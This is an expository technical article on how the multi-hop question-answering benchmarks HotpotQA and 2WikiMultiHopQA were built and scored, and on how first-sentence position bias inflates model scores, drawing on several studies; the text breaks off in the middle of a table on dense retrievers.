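# Positional and annotation shortcuts in multi-hop question answering benchmarks

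## How multi-hop benchmarks are built and scored

In multi-hop question answering, a system gets a question and a collection of texts and has to combine facts from at least two of the texts to find the answer. Earlier reading tests required little of this. SQuAD, a popular dataset from 2016, pairs each question with a single paragraph, and matching the question with one sentence of that paragraph is usually enough. HotpotQA (2018), 2WikiMultiHopQA (2020) and MuSiQue (2022) have since become standard benchmarks for multi-hop question answering. Researchers still report scores on them in 2026, for instance to compare systems for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from passages that a search step has fetched.

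A question counts as multi-hop if its author intended it to need facts from two or more paragraphs. Each of those facts is one hop. The gold paragraphs are the ones that contain these facts, and the supporting facts are the sentences that the dataset's makers mark as necessary.

Many of the questions are bridge questions, in which the first hop identifies an entity and the second hop asks about it. *Select, Answer and Explain* (Tu, Huang et al., 2019) includes an example from HotpotQA that asks which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The paragraph on the film names the actress, Shirley Temple, and the paragraph on Temple gives the answer, Chief of Protocol. Temple is the bridge entity, which the question does not name. A comparison question names both entities and asks how they differ on a shared property, as in "Who has played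 for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The two facts can be found in either order, since neither is needed to find the other.

### HotpotQA

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) first asked crowd workers to write questions that needed every paragraph in an arbitrary set. Most sets didn't allow a meaningful question, so the team used Wikipedia's hyperlinks to find related paragraphs instead.

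The HotpotQA team took the opening paragraph of each article in a copy of English Wikipedia from October 1, 2017. (In the version for search over the whole encyclopedia, this means the first paragraph with more than 50 characters after links are removed, according to the HotpotQA website.) If the opening paragraph of article A linked to article B, the two became a candidate pair, with the subject of B as the likely bridge entity. Some subjects make poor bridges. Many pages link to countries but have little in common with them, and crowd workers can hardly ask a sensible two-step question about a technical protocol. The team drew up 591 categories of popular pages, checked sample pairs from each by hand, and took bridge entities only from the categories likely to allow a multi-hop question.

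For comparison questions, they drew two entities at random from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a linked pair about three quarters of the time and a pair from a list otherwise. Some comparison questions are yes/no questions, to prevent them from being answered using only one article. Someone who has read only the article on Iron Maiden can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but asking whether the two bands come from the same country requires information about both.

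The worker who wrote a question also marked the sentences that determine its answer, and these became the supporting facts. The choice of sentences depends a good deal on the worker's judgment. When Yang and colleagues had at least three other workers redo 1,000 of the questions, the workers agreed less on the supporting facts than on the answers. According to *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences* (2021), 70.4% of the training questions have exactly two supporting facts, and 60.0% of the supporting facts are the first sentence of their paragraph.

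The finished dataset has 112,779 questions and two evaluation settings. In the distractor setting, the system gets ten paragraphs in shuffled order, two gold and eight distractors. To find the distractors, Yang and colleagues used the question as a search query over Wikipedia and ranked paragraphs by bigram TF-IDF, which measures how many words and pairs of neighboring words a paragraph shares with the query, with more weight for rare ones. Because TF-IDF measures only overlap in wording, a distractor may share much of the question's wording and still contain nothing that could pass for an answer.

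In the full-wiki setting, the system gets only the question and has to search the opening paragraphs of all of Wikipedia's more than five million articles. The 2018 baseline, a recurrent neural network, had an answer F1 (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) of 58.99 on the distractor test set but only 34.40 on the full-wiki test set. Nearly all of the drop was on bridge questions. On the development set, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 43.41% to 19.76% for bridge questions, but only from 48.55% to 43.87% for comparison questions, which contain both names to search for.

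### 2WikiMultiHopQA

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, used no crowd workers and generated their questions from Wikidata, a collaborative database that stores facts as subject-property-object triples. One triple gives Summit Entertainment as the distributor of the film *La La Land*, and another gives Bernd Eichinger as the founder of Summit Entertainment. Chaining the two triples and applying a template produces a question about who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*.

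Compositional questions, which chain two relations through a linking entity, are the largest group in 2WikiMultihopQA, with 86,979 of its 192,606 questions. Another 57,989 are comparison questions. Their templates were made by replacing the names in HotpotQA's training comparison questions with slots, and templates that tended to produce single-hop questions were discarded. The 40,160 bridge-comparison questions combine the two kinds, for example by asking which of two films has the director who was born first, and each needs four gold paragraphs. The smallest group, 7,478 inference questions, expresses two hops as one relation. For example, a question about someone's maternal grandfather requires finding the mother and then her father. These questions were built using 28 logical rules that had been checked by hand.

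A Wikidata triple is useful for a reading test only if the text contains the same fact, so each generated question had to pass some checks. For bridge questions, the paragraph on the first entity had to mention the bridge entity but not the answer, and the paragraph on the bridge entity had to mention the answer. The team also dropped questions with more than one correct answer.

Ho and colleagues labelled the supporting facts automatically. For each triple, their program marked the first sentence in the subject's article that contains the object's name. The procedure takes little work and is consistent, but it can mark a sentence that does not state the fact. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as the husband of Rakel Dink, a human rights activist, but the first sentence in her article that contains his name only describes her as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. They wrote rules to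 catch such cases, then checked 100 training questions by hand and found a mismatch in eight. Taking the first match also favors sentences near the top of the article.

To choose distractors, Ho and colleagues started, as in HotpotQA, with the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs that overlap most with the question. They used the entity type of the gold paragraphs to select eight of these (six when there are four gold paragraphs), so the context again has ten paragraphs in shuffled order.

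### How the questions reached training and test sets

In both datasets the division into training and test data depends on what a baseline model could already solve.

Yang and colleagues first read between three and ten questions from each of the workers who had written the most, who together accounted for more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they put all of that worker's questions into a subset called train-easy. They ran three-fold cross-validation on the remaining questions, training the baseline on two thirds and testing it on the other third, in rotation. The baseline answered 60% of these questions correctly and with high confidence, and those became train-medium. They divided the rest at random into train-hard, the development set and the two test sets.

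Ho and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to test a single-hop version of the language model BERT on the whole dataset. Its average F1 was 86.7%, and they put every question it solved in the training set.

| Subset | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| train-easy (mostly single-hop) | 18,089 | none |
| train-medium (solved by the baseline) | 56,814 | 154,878 |
| train-hard | 15,661 | 12,576 |
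| development | 7,405 | 12,576 |
| test | 7,405 for each setting | 12,576 |

In HotpotQA, 83% of the training questions are either mostly single-hop or solved by the 2018 baseline. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a single-hop model solved 92% of the training questions. There was good reason to keep these questions, since removing the easy and medium subsets from training lowered the answer F1 of a HotpotQA baseline (trained without supporting facts) from 56.19 to 43.61. But a model trained on such data learns mostly from questions that simple methods could solve, so whatever regularity made them solvable is overrepresented in what it learns.

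The filter made the development and test sets harder for the models used as filters, but it is less clear that it made them more multi-hop. Yang and colleagues classified samples by hand and judged 93.3% of train-medium to be multi-hop, compared with 92.0% of the development set. The mix of question types did change. Questions that ask for one entity with several properties, such as "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?", made up 32.0% of train-medium and 15.0% of the development set. In that example, the nickname alone may be enough to find the player. From a sample of 100 development and test questions, Yang and colleagues also estimated that about 6% can be answered from one paragraph, a figure that later researchers had reason to revisit.

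### Selector and reader

Most systems for these benchmarks use a selector, which picks paragraphs from the context, and a reader, which extracts or writes the answer from those paragraphs. *From Easy to Hard* (Li, Lei and Yang, 2022) presents a simple version for HotpotQA's distractor setting.

1. A pretrained language model reads the question together with one paragraph and gives the pair a relevance score. It repeats this for all ten paragraphs, and the selector keeps the one with the highest score.
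2. A second model reads the question, the paragraph already chosen and one of the other nine, and scores the combination. The best of the nine becomes the second paragraph.
3. The reader takes the question and the two chosen paragraphs as one text. For each position it estimates whether the answer starts or ends there. The words "yes" and "no" stand at the front of the text, so the reader can pick them as answers too.
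4. For each sentence the reader also decides whether it is a supporting fact.

Step 2 is there for the bridge questions. In the *Kiss and Tell* example, a model needs the film's paragraph to identify Shirley Temple as the person to look up. With the larger version of their language model, Li and colleagues' selector chose exactly the two gold paragraphs for 96.32% of development questions. With the smaller version, it did so for 95.53%, which fell to 89.10% when they removed the second step and took the two highest-scoring paragraphs from the first. Scoring each paragraph separately was therefore enough to find the right pair for almost nine in ten questions. Some of these were comparison questions, which contain both names and need no chain, but comparison questions are a minority of the dataset.

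Other selectors link the paragraphs differently. Tu and colleagues had a language model turn each paragraph, together with the question, into a summary vector. An attention layer then lets these vectors influence one another before the selector compares the paragraphs in pairs and ranks them. *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the stepwise approach to questions with more than two hops. Its selector adds one paragraph at a time, keeps several partial chains in case the highest-scoring first paragraph is wrong, and stops when the scores fall below a threshold. The selector picked the gold paragraphs of 2WikiMultiHopQA with 99.9% precision. Zhang and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a large language model, as the reader, with a few examples in the prompt instead of training.

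Current work on retrieval-augmented generation keeps this division of labor but often uses neither of the two original context settings. *SAG* (2026) tests its retrieval method on 1,000 development questions from each dataset, searching a pool of gold and distractor paragraphs with 9,811 passages for HotpotQA and 6,119 for 2WikiMultiHopQA. *CQC-RAG* (2026), which also presents a retrieval method, similarly uses 1,000 HotpotQA validation questions and takes their candidate paragraphs as the corpus. These pools are far larger than the ten paragraphs of one original setting and far smaller than the five million of the other, so scores from 2026 are not comparable with those on the older leaderboards.

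### The scores

HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, first normalizes both the system's answer and the reference answer: it puts them in lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 otherwise. Answer F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

- P(ans) = shared words / words in the system's answer
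- R(ans) = shared words / words in the reference answer
- answer F1 = 2 × P(ans) × R(ans) / (P(ans) + R(ans))

P stands for precision and R for recall. If either answer is "yes" or "no" and the other one differs, the score is zero.

Supporting-fact F1 has the same form, with sentences in place of words:

- P(sup) = correctly marked sentences / all sentences that the system marked
- R(sup) = correctly marked sentences / all supporting facts
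- supporting-fact F1 = 2 × P(sup) × R(sup) / (P(sup) + R(sup))

The joint score multiplies the precisions and the recalls before it combines them:

- P(joint) = P(ans) × P(sup)
- R(joint) = R(ans) × R(sup)
- joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint))

Joint EM is 1 only if the answer and the full set of supporting facts are exactly right. The script computes every score for each question and then averages across questions, so a system's joint F1 cannot be calculated from its average precision and recall.

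The *Kiss and Tell* question has three supporting facts, the first sentence of the paragraph on the film and the first two sentences of the paragraph on Shirley Temple. The reference answer is "Chief of Protocol". A system might read only the Temple paragraph, mark its first two sentences as supporting facts and answer "Chief of Protocol of the United States". After normalization this answer has six words, and three of them match the reference.

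| | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Supporting facts | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Joint | 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50 | 1.00 × 0.67 = 0.67 | 0.57 | 0 |

If the system had stopped after "Chief of Protocol", it would have scored 1 on answer EM and answer F1, and 0.80 on joint F1, even though it never used the paragraph on the film, which is the first hop of the question. It would have scored 0 only on supporting-fact EM and joint EM, which require a complete set of supporting facts.

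For 2WikiMultiHopQA, Ho and colleagues added a third task, in which the system has to output the triples that connect the question to the answer. The precision and recall of those triples are also factors in the joint score, which makes it very strict. Their 2020 baseline had an answer F1 of 43.93 on the test set but a joint F1 of 5.41, because it rarely produced the right triples.

Measures with the same name are no longer always computed the same way. *OptiSet* (2026), a method for choosing sets of passages, uses a non-strict EM that accepts any output containing the reference answer, so the long answer in the example above would score 1 instead of 0. *SAG* reports F1 along with grades from a language model judge. An EM score on HotpotQA from 2026 may therefore differ from one from 2020 in both the scoring rule and the paragraphs the system had to search.

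### What an inflated score is

On HotpotQA's distractor leaderboard, joint F1 rose from 40.16 for the 2018 baseline to 76.54 for the system of Li and colleagues in 2022. Yang and colleagues had measured 82.55 for a crowd worker on a different sample of 1,000 questions. The scores don't test whether a system combined facts to reach its answers, so they don't show that by 2022 systems did this almost as well as people. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* that a system can find both the answer and the supporting facts by judging pieces of the context separately, without connecting them.

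A multi-hop benchmark score overstates multi-hop reasoning to the extent that it includes correct answers that did not depend on the intended evidence. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways an answer can depend on a hop. A hop is conceptually necessary if the context no longer contains enough information to reach the answer when the hop's part is removed. It is behaviorally necessary for a given model if the model answers correctly with the full context but incorrectly without that part. Dataset makers can at best ensure conceptual necessity. A model may answer correctly without the hop's part of the context because it learned which posts Shirley Temple held from its training data, finds the missing fact in a paragraph not labelled as evidence, or picks the only phrase in the context that looks like a government post.

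Whether a score is inflated thus depends on the model as well as the dataset, since the same question can be a fair test of one system but not of another. A score can be inflated even if every answer is correct. That is fine for someone who only wants to know which post Shirley Temple held, but misleading when the score is used as evidence that the system can handle a chain of facts it has not seen before.

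The definition also doesn't establish whether a model ignored a hop that was present. A model that still answers correctly after a hop is removed did not need that hop, but it might read both paragraphs when it has them and rely on memory when it does not. Difficulty is a separate matter. As Tao and colleagues point out, adding noise to the context can lower every model's score without making the remaining correct answers depend more on the intended evidence.

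## Supporting facts in the first sentence

First-sentence bias is the clustering of supporting facts and answers at the top of paragraphs. In HotpotQA's training questions, 60.0% of the supporting facts are first sentences, so a system can find much of the labelled evidence by reading only those sentences. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) lists position bias as one of four kinds of shortcut that researchers have found in reading tests, along with matching the expected type of answer, overlap in wording, and statistical regularities in the data.

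### Why the evidence comes first

The first sentence of a Wikipedia article about a person gives the name and the dates of birth and death, and usually the nationality and occupation. For a film, it tends to give the year, the country and the director. Both datasets take their paragraphs from the top of articles. Yang and colleagues chose opening paragraphs for HotpotQA because they often contain a lot of information to ask about.

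Fact-checking datasets suggest that the choice of text affects how often the first sentence contains evidence. FEVER, published in 2018, asks systems to check short claims against the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and for 41% of its claims the first sentence is evidence. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, built a similar dataset but had workers mark evidence throughout each article, section by section. In that dataset, the first sentence of a section was enough to settle the claim in only a quarter of cases. Introductions were still the part of the article most likely to contain evidence for or against the claim. About 70% did, compared with 38% of all sections in the training data. The choice of text may not explain the whole gap, because workers made up FEVER's claims, while Thorne and colleagues started from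 questions that people had typed into a search engine.

In 2WikiMultiHopQA the questions themselves also point to the first sentence. Ho and colleagues wrote 42 templates in 2020 for comparing two people:

| Property compared | Templates |
|---|---|
| Occupation | 18 |
| Country of citizenship | 11 |
| Date of birth | 7 |
| Date of death | 3 |
| Age, from both dates | 2 |
| Place of birth | 1 |

A biography's first sentence usually covers everything in this list except the place of birth. The templates for films ask about the release date, country of origin, director and producer, and those for mountains, rivers, islands, lakes and villages ask only about the country. The program could only use properties that Wikidata lists for both subjects, so template counts don't match question counts. But a reader would find most of these properties early in the paragraph.

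Some steps taken to keep the data clean probably strengthened the pattern. Wikipedia and Wikidata agree well on dates but less well on occupations. For instance, Wikipedia describes Ebenezer Adam as a Ghanaian educationist and politician, while Wikidata lists only "politician". Ho and colleagues therefore kept to properties on which the two sources mostly agree, and checked the unreliable ones by hand. Their automatic labels also favor early sentences, because they mark the first sentence that contains the value, which the team assumed to be the most important.

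The team ruled out questions that involve inferring a person's nationality from their place of birth and the country it lies in. The Wikipedia paragraph about the person usually gives the nationality already, so these questions can usually be answered without a second hop.

The supporting facts for bridge questions appear further down the paragraph. The second hop can ask for a spouse, employer, award, cause of death or place of burial, and introductions often give these facts in later sentences.

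*Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by the creators of 2WikiMultiHopQA, sorts the supporting facts in the development sets into first sentences and all others. It reports a bias toward the first sentence in HotpotQA, in a small subset of HotpotQA and, most strongly, in 2WikiMultiHopQA. In both 2WikiMultiHopQA and the HotpotQA subset, the bias was stronger for comparison questions than for bridge questions. Most answers to 2WikiMultiHopQA's comparison questions also lie in first sentences. This is expected, because the answer is often the name of one of the two subjects, and a Wikipedia article normally begins with its subject's name.

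### What a first-sentence rule scores

A rule can mark only the first sentence of each gold paragraph as a supporting fact, without using the question. Its score on each question then depends on where the annotated supporting facts appear in those paragraphs.

One HotpotQA question asks for the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. Its two gold paragraphs are about the album *Return to Olympus* (sentences 1 to 3) and Mother Love Bone (sentences 4 to 8), and the supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The rule of marking the first sentence of each gold paragraph selects sentences 1 and 4. Both are correct, so precision is 2/2, but recall is only 2/5.

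One question in 2WikiMultiHopQA is "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" The paragraph about each man opens with his name and his dates of birth and death, and the supporting facts are those two opening sentences. Choosing the first sentence of each of these paragraphs therefore gets a perfect supporting-fact score on this question.

Choosing the first sentence of each paragraph finds neither supporting fact for another question from the same dataset, which asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The earl's paragraph names his parents in its third sentence, and his father's paragraph names the grandfather in its second.

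| Question | Supporting facts | Marked by the rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother Love Bone (bridge) | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1, 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Einstein or Lincoln (comparison) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| John Cecil (inference) | 3, 5 | 1, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score of 0.57 on the first question is generous because the two sentences the rule marks do not connect the bands. Sentence 1 calls *Return to Olympus* the only album by Malfunkshun, the band that is the answer. Sentence 4 only introduces Mother Love Bone as a rock band from Seattle. Neither mentions Andrew Wood, the singer who belonged to both bands and died before "Apple" came out. On the Einstein question, the rule marks all the evidence needed, but it would mark the same sentences if the question asked which man was a physicist.

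In *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences*, Luo, Chen and Baral tested a version of this rule as a baseline on HotpotQA's full development set. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to pick two of the ten paragraphs, then marked the first sentence of each as a supporting fact. A second baseline used RoBERTa to judge every sentence separately, and their main model judged paragraphs and sentences together. The table compares these with the 2018 baseline of Yang and colleagues.

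| Method | Right pair of paragraphs | Supporting-fact F1 | Supporting-fact EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | not reported | 66.66 | 21.95 |
| First sentence of two chosen paragraphs | 90.44 | 60.20 | 27.30 |
| Each sentence judged separately | 69.70 | 72.02 | 28.12 |
| Paragraphs and sentences judged together | 91.11 | 85.82 | 59.17 |

The first-sentence rule had a higher EM than the 2018 baseline, which was trained to predict supporting facts on tens of thousands of labelled questions. The comparison favors the rule because the rule relies on RoBERTa to choose the paragraphs, and RoBERTa is much better at this than the older network. But once the paragraphs are chosen, the rule picks their first sentences without further reading, and it still gets the complete set of supporting facts right for 27.30% of the questions. A system can therefore get an F1 of about 60 on HotpotQA by finding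 the right paragraphs and choosing their first sentences.

The main model's 59.17 EM is more than twice the rule's score, so by 2021 systems were doing much more than marking first sentences as supporting facts. First-sentence bias raises the baseline for supporting-fact scores, but it can't explain how well good systems did.

### How a reader learns the position

A reader model can learn a positional shortcut during training, without a hand-written rule. Most early reader models estimate where in the text the answer starts and ends, and are trained to assign high probability to the correct positions. If those positions are usually near the top of the text, a model can reduce its error by favoring the top, regardless of the question.

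Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, tested how strongly answer position can bias a model, using the single-paragraph questions of SQuAD. The answer is in the first sentence for 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions. They trained models on only those questions and compared them with models trained on a random sample of the same size. They tested both on the ordinary development set, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence.

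BERT had an F1 of 85.06 when trained on the random sample and 37.48 when trained only on examples with the answer in the first sentence. The second model scored 85.81 when the answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 when it was anywhere else. With the same first-sentence training, BiDAF, an older recurrent network, fell to 27.92 and XLNet fell to 45.27. XLNet's drop was slightly smaller than BERT's, perhaps because it encodes the distances between words instead of their absolute positions in the text.

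Training on long passages whose later sentences never contained an answer taught BERT to ignore those sentences, which hurt its performance. When Ko and colleagues cut each training passage down to its first sentence, BERT recovered to 81.18 with the same questions and answers, so the questions were not the cause. When they kept the passages whole but shuffled the sentences, it reached 81.90. In the biased BERT, the final layer retained more information about individual words at the front of the passage than about later ones, and the scores for possible answer positions closely followed this pattern.

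Shuffling sentences is a poor remedy, since it destroys the order that a reader needs to follow a text. Ko and colleagues instead combined the reader's prediction with a position prior, which records where answers tend to lie in the training set. For each word i, let p(i) be the reader's probability that the answer starts there, and b(i) the value of the prior. The simplest combination, called a product of experts, is:

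- q(i) = softmax(log p(i) + log b(i))

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so q(i) is proportional to p(i) × b(i). The second version adds a weight that the system learns:

- q(i) = softmax(log p(i) + g(X) × log b(i))

Here X is the reader's internal representation of the text, and g(X) is a positive number computed from it. The same formulas apply to the end of the answer. Training adjusts the reader so that q assigns a high probability to the right word. At test time, the reader drops the prior and answers from p alone.

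The position prior accounts for the part of the prediction that position can explain. For the first-sentence training set, Ko and colleagues set the log prior, log b(i), to 1 for every word in the first sentence and to 0 for all other words.

| Combination | Probability of the first sentence |
|---|---|
| Reader alone | 0.10 |
| Product of experts | 0.23 |
| Learned weight of 7.42 | 0.995 |

The learned weight averages 7.42 in the BERT experiment. This multiplies the odds of each first-sentence word by about 1,700, compared with 2.7 for the plain product. With the plain product, the reader can still cut its error a lot by learning to prefer the first sentence. The learned weight already supplies that preference, so the reader can improve only by working out which words of the sentence answer the question.

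When all the training answers were in the first sentence, the plain product raised BERT's F1 only from 37.48 to 42.24. The learned weight raised it to 81.64 overall and 79.79 on questions whose answer lies beyond the first sentence. With the learned weight, XLNet reached 79.16 and BiDAF 62.84. The method also worked when all the training answers were in the second sentence, raising BERT's F1 from 43.14 to 80.36. It helped less on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. There, it raised the F1 of BERT trained only on first-sentence answers from 27.99 to 44.50, compared with 69.94 when BERT was trained on the full training set.

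It is less clear how much of this carries over to multi-hop benchmarks. Ko and colleagues note that they studied single paragraphs. A multi-hop context has several first sentences, so a model would have to learn to recognize the start of each paragraph, not just the start of the text. Their training set was also an extreme case. BERT trained on all of SQuAD, where a third of the answers are in first sentences, scored about the same on those answers (88.68) as on the rest (88.61), so a moderate skew may do no harm. Comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA are closer to the extreme case because most of their answers are in first sentences.

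An ordinary test score would not show whether a model relies on position. Ko and colleagues note that doing so can raise the score on a test set with the same distribution of answers as the training set. In both multi-hop datasets, the training and test questions come from the same construction process.

### Four altered test sets

Ho and colleagues (2023) tested whether multi-hop readers depend on first sentences by moving the evidence. Their system selects paragraphs, joins them into one text and reads it with BigBird, a language model designed for long inputs. They trained one version on answers alone and others on supporting facts and triples as well.

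They then made four altered versions of the 2WikiMultiHopQA development set, adding one or two sentences to each paragraph so that the original first sentence no longer came first. The questions and answers stayed the same.

- **AddUnrelated** adds a sentence that has nothing to do with the paragraph. The sentence comes at random from a collection of revised sentences from academic writing and has between 12 and 20 tokens (words or pieces of words).
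- **AddRelated** adds a harmless sentence about the paragraph's subject. The team wrote several templates for each type of subject, such as "#Name is a nice film", and put the paragraph's title in place of "#Name".
- **Add2** adds both sentences, first the related one and then the unrelated one.
- **Add2Swap** adds the same two kinds of sentence in the opposite order.

The new sentences don't change what the paragraph says about its subject, so a model that looks for the relevant fact should still find it in its new position. The table shows the EM of the version trained only on answers, with bridge-comparison questions counted as comparison questions. The relative drop is the fall in points divided by the original score.

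| Test set | Comparison EM | Relative drop | Bridge EM | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.98 | | 66.10 | |
| AddRelated | 73.60 | 6.8% | 65.73 | 0.6% |
| Add2 | 61.61 | 22.0% | 64.55 | 2.3% |
| AddUnrelated | 59.51 | 24.7% | 65.01 | 1.7% |
| Add2Swap | 51.13 | 35.3% | 64.42 | 2.5% |

On Add2Swap, the system lost 27.85 points on comparison questions and 1.68 on bridge questions. Comparison questions make up 46% of the development set and account for about 12.8 of the 13.7 points lost overall.

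The remaining EM of 51.13 is close to chance. A comparison question in this dataset typically has two possible answers, either two names or "yes" and "no", and Ho and colleagues balanced the numbers of "yes" and "no" questions when they built the dataset. Choosing between the two answers at random would give an EM of about 50. The original score was 29 points above that level, and almost all of this margin disappeared on Add2Swap. The reader was not necessarily guessing, since it may have missed some questions by picking a wrong phrase and answered others properly. But an average this close to chance is weak evidence that it could still compare two dates.

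### Whether position explains the fall

AddRelated lowered scores on comparison questions by 5.4 points, and AddUnrelated lowered them by 19.5. Each adds one sentence, so the drops should be about the same if all that mattered were whether the evidence comes first. Length could explain part of the difference, because a sentence made from a template tends to be shorter and so moves the evidence by fewer words.

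Performance fell 17.4 points on Add2 and 27.9 on Add2Swap. Length can't explain this difference, because both sets add the same kinds of sentence and move the evidence equally far. The drop on Add2 was also slightly smaller than on AddUnrelated, although Add2 adds more text. The content at the start of the paragraph evidently matters, as well as how far down the evidence is.

One possible reason is that the related sentence starts with the subject's name, as the original first sentence usually does. Under AddRelated and Add2, a paragraph about a film still opens with the film's title, which may also be the answer to the question. Under AddUnrelated and Add2Swap, it opens with a sentence from an academic paper. A model that has learned to look for a name at the start of a paragraph, with the facts straight after it, would do worst under AddUnrelated and Add2Swap. The results fit this order,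 except that AddUnrelated and Add2 are nearly level. In Add2 the name still comes first, but an irrelevant sentence separates it from the date.

The loss on comparison questions probably doesn't come from unrelated sentences confusing the reader, because the team altered the paragraphs for bridge questions in the same way, and scores on those fell by at most 1.7 points. The paragraph selector is also an unlikely cause, since it starts by matching titles or names with the question, and comparison questions contain both names. A test set with the unrelated sentence at the end of each paragraph would help, because the evidence would stay in place. Any loss on that set could be attributed to confusion and subtracted from the losses on the other sets.

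The altered sets are good evidence that the reader answered many comparison questions by relying on how Wikipedia paragraphs begin. They are weaker evidence that it relied on the first sentence as such, and the 35% drop does not measure the share of answers that came from position alone.

The results for HotpotQA are much less clear. Ho and colleagues needed questions with labelled triples, which HotpotQA lacks, so they used a subset that another team had given similar labels. This left 3,671 training questions and 917 development questions, and the reader saw only the gold paragraphs. On the 202 comparison questions, the answers-only version fell from 56.44 EM to 48.51 on Add2Swap, a difference of 16 questions. On bridge questions it fell from 51.89 to 50.63.

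Ho and colleagues generated every altered set five times because the added sentences are partly random. Over all HotpotQA questions in the subset, the relative drop in EM on AddUnrelated ranged from 0.2% to 4.8%, which is too small and variable to be strong evidence either way. They suggest that first-sentence bias in the subset is not strong enough to matter, and only 22% of its questions are comparison questions. They did not make altered versions of the full HotpotQA development set, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

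### Training on supporting facts and triples

A model that must also identify its evidence might rely less on the answer's position. Ho and colleagues tested this by training four versions of their system. One learned only to predict answers, one also learned to mark supporting facts, one also learned to predict triples such as ("Albert Einstein", "date of birth", "14 March 1879"), and one learned all three tasks.

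On the original 2WikiMultiHopQA development set, the additional tasks helped a little. EM rose from 72.03 for answers alone to 73.60 for all three tasks. The differences on the altered sets were larger. This table gives the relative drop in EM over all questions, averaged over the five generated versions of each set:

| Training tasks | AddUnrelated | AddRelated | Add2 | Add2Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
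| Answers only | 13.4% | 3.6% | 12.3% | 19.0% |
| Answers and supporting facts | 11.0% | 4.2% | 11.2% | 17.6% |
| Answers and triples | 7.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| All three | 8.9% | 3.2% | 9.1% | 14.5% |

Ho and colleagues conclude that using the two kinds of extra task together helps prevent reasoning shortcuts. Most of the benefit came from the triples. Supporting facts alone reduced the drop by one or two points on three of the sets and increased it on AddRelated. Adding them to the triples made the drop slightly larger on every set. On bridge questions, the version with supporting facts but no triples lost more than the answers-only version, 4.8% against 2.5% on Add2Swap.

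The experiment does not test why this happens, but a plausible reason is that the supporting-fact labels have the same first-sentence bias as the answers, so a reader can match them by marking first sentences. To predict a triple, the reader has to identify two entities and how they are related, and a sentence's position helps little with that.

Even the best versions remained fragile. On comparison questions in Add2Swap, training with triples raised EM from 51.13 to 60.42, which was still 23% below the same system's score of 78.86 on the original questions.

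On the HotpotQA subset, the triples seemed to do harm. On three of the four sets, the version trained on answers and triples had the largest drop and the version trained on answers and supporting facts had the smallest. Triples in 2WikiMultiHopQA use 33 relations, while the crowd-written labels in the HotpotQA subset use 2,526, even after the team merged similar ones. The system predicted all the triples for 46% of questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA but for fewer than 7% in the subset, so the answer task had less to gain. Ho and colleagues also note that the weak position bias may have left little to correct. In a revised version of their survey, they describe these results as "quite sensitive to the datasets".

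The differences between the four versions should be treated with some caution even on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The five repetitions vary the added sentences but use the same random seed for training, so they don't show how much the results would change if the same system were trained again with a different seed.

Depending less on first sentences also did not make the system better at following a changed question. Ho and colleagues built another test set by reversing comparison questions, for example asking who was born later instead of first, and replacing each bridge question with one of its steps. The version trained only on answers scored 37.09 EM on this set, and the version trained on all three tasks scored 34.19. Training on triples may have helped the system find dates, but it did not teach the system to use them as the question required.

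### Early evidence and current retrievers

The readers in these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and were trained to select answers from the text. Many current systems instead use a large language model to write the answer. Ko and colleagues expected models that generate answers to suffer less from position bias, but left this to future work. A language model that has not been trained on a benchmark's questions also cannot learn from them where the answers lie.

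First-sentence bias can still affect the search step. Many systems now use dense retrievers, which turn the question and each document into lists of numbers and return the documents whose lists are most similar to the question's. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) tested the same evidence sentence at the start and at the end of a document and found that retrievers tended to score the document higher when the evidence came first.

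HotpotQA rewards this preference. For *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), researchers trained several retrievers in four ways, with the evidence at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the training documents, or spread evenly. They tested them on HotpotQA, FEVER and SciFact, a dataset for checking scientific claims against research abstracts. These are the retrieval scores for ModernBERT-large, the larger version of a recent language model in the BERT family:

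| Evidence in the training documents | HotpotQA | FEVER | SciFact |
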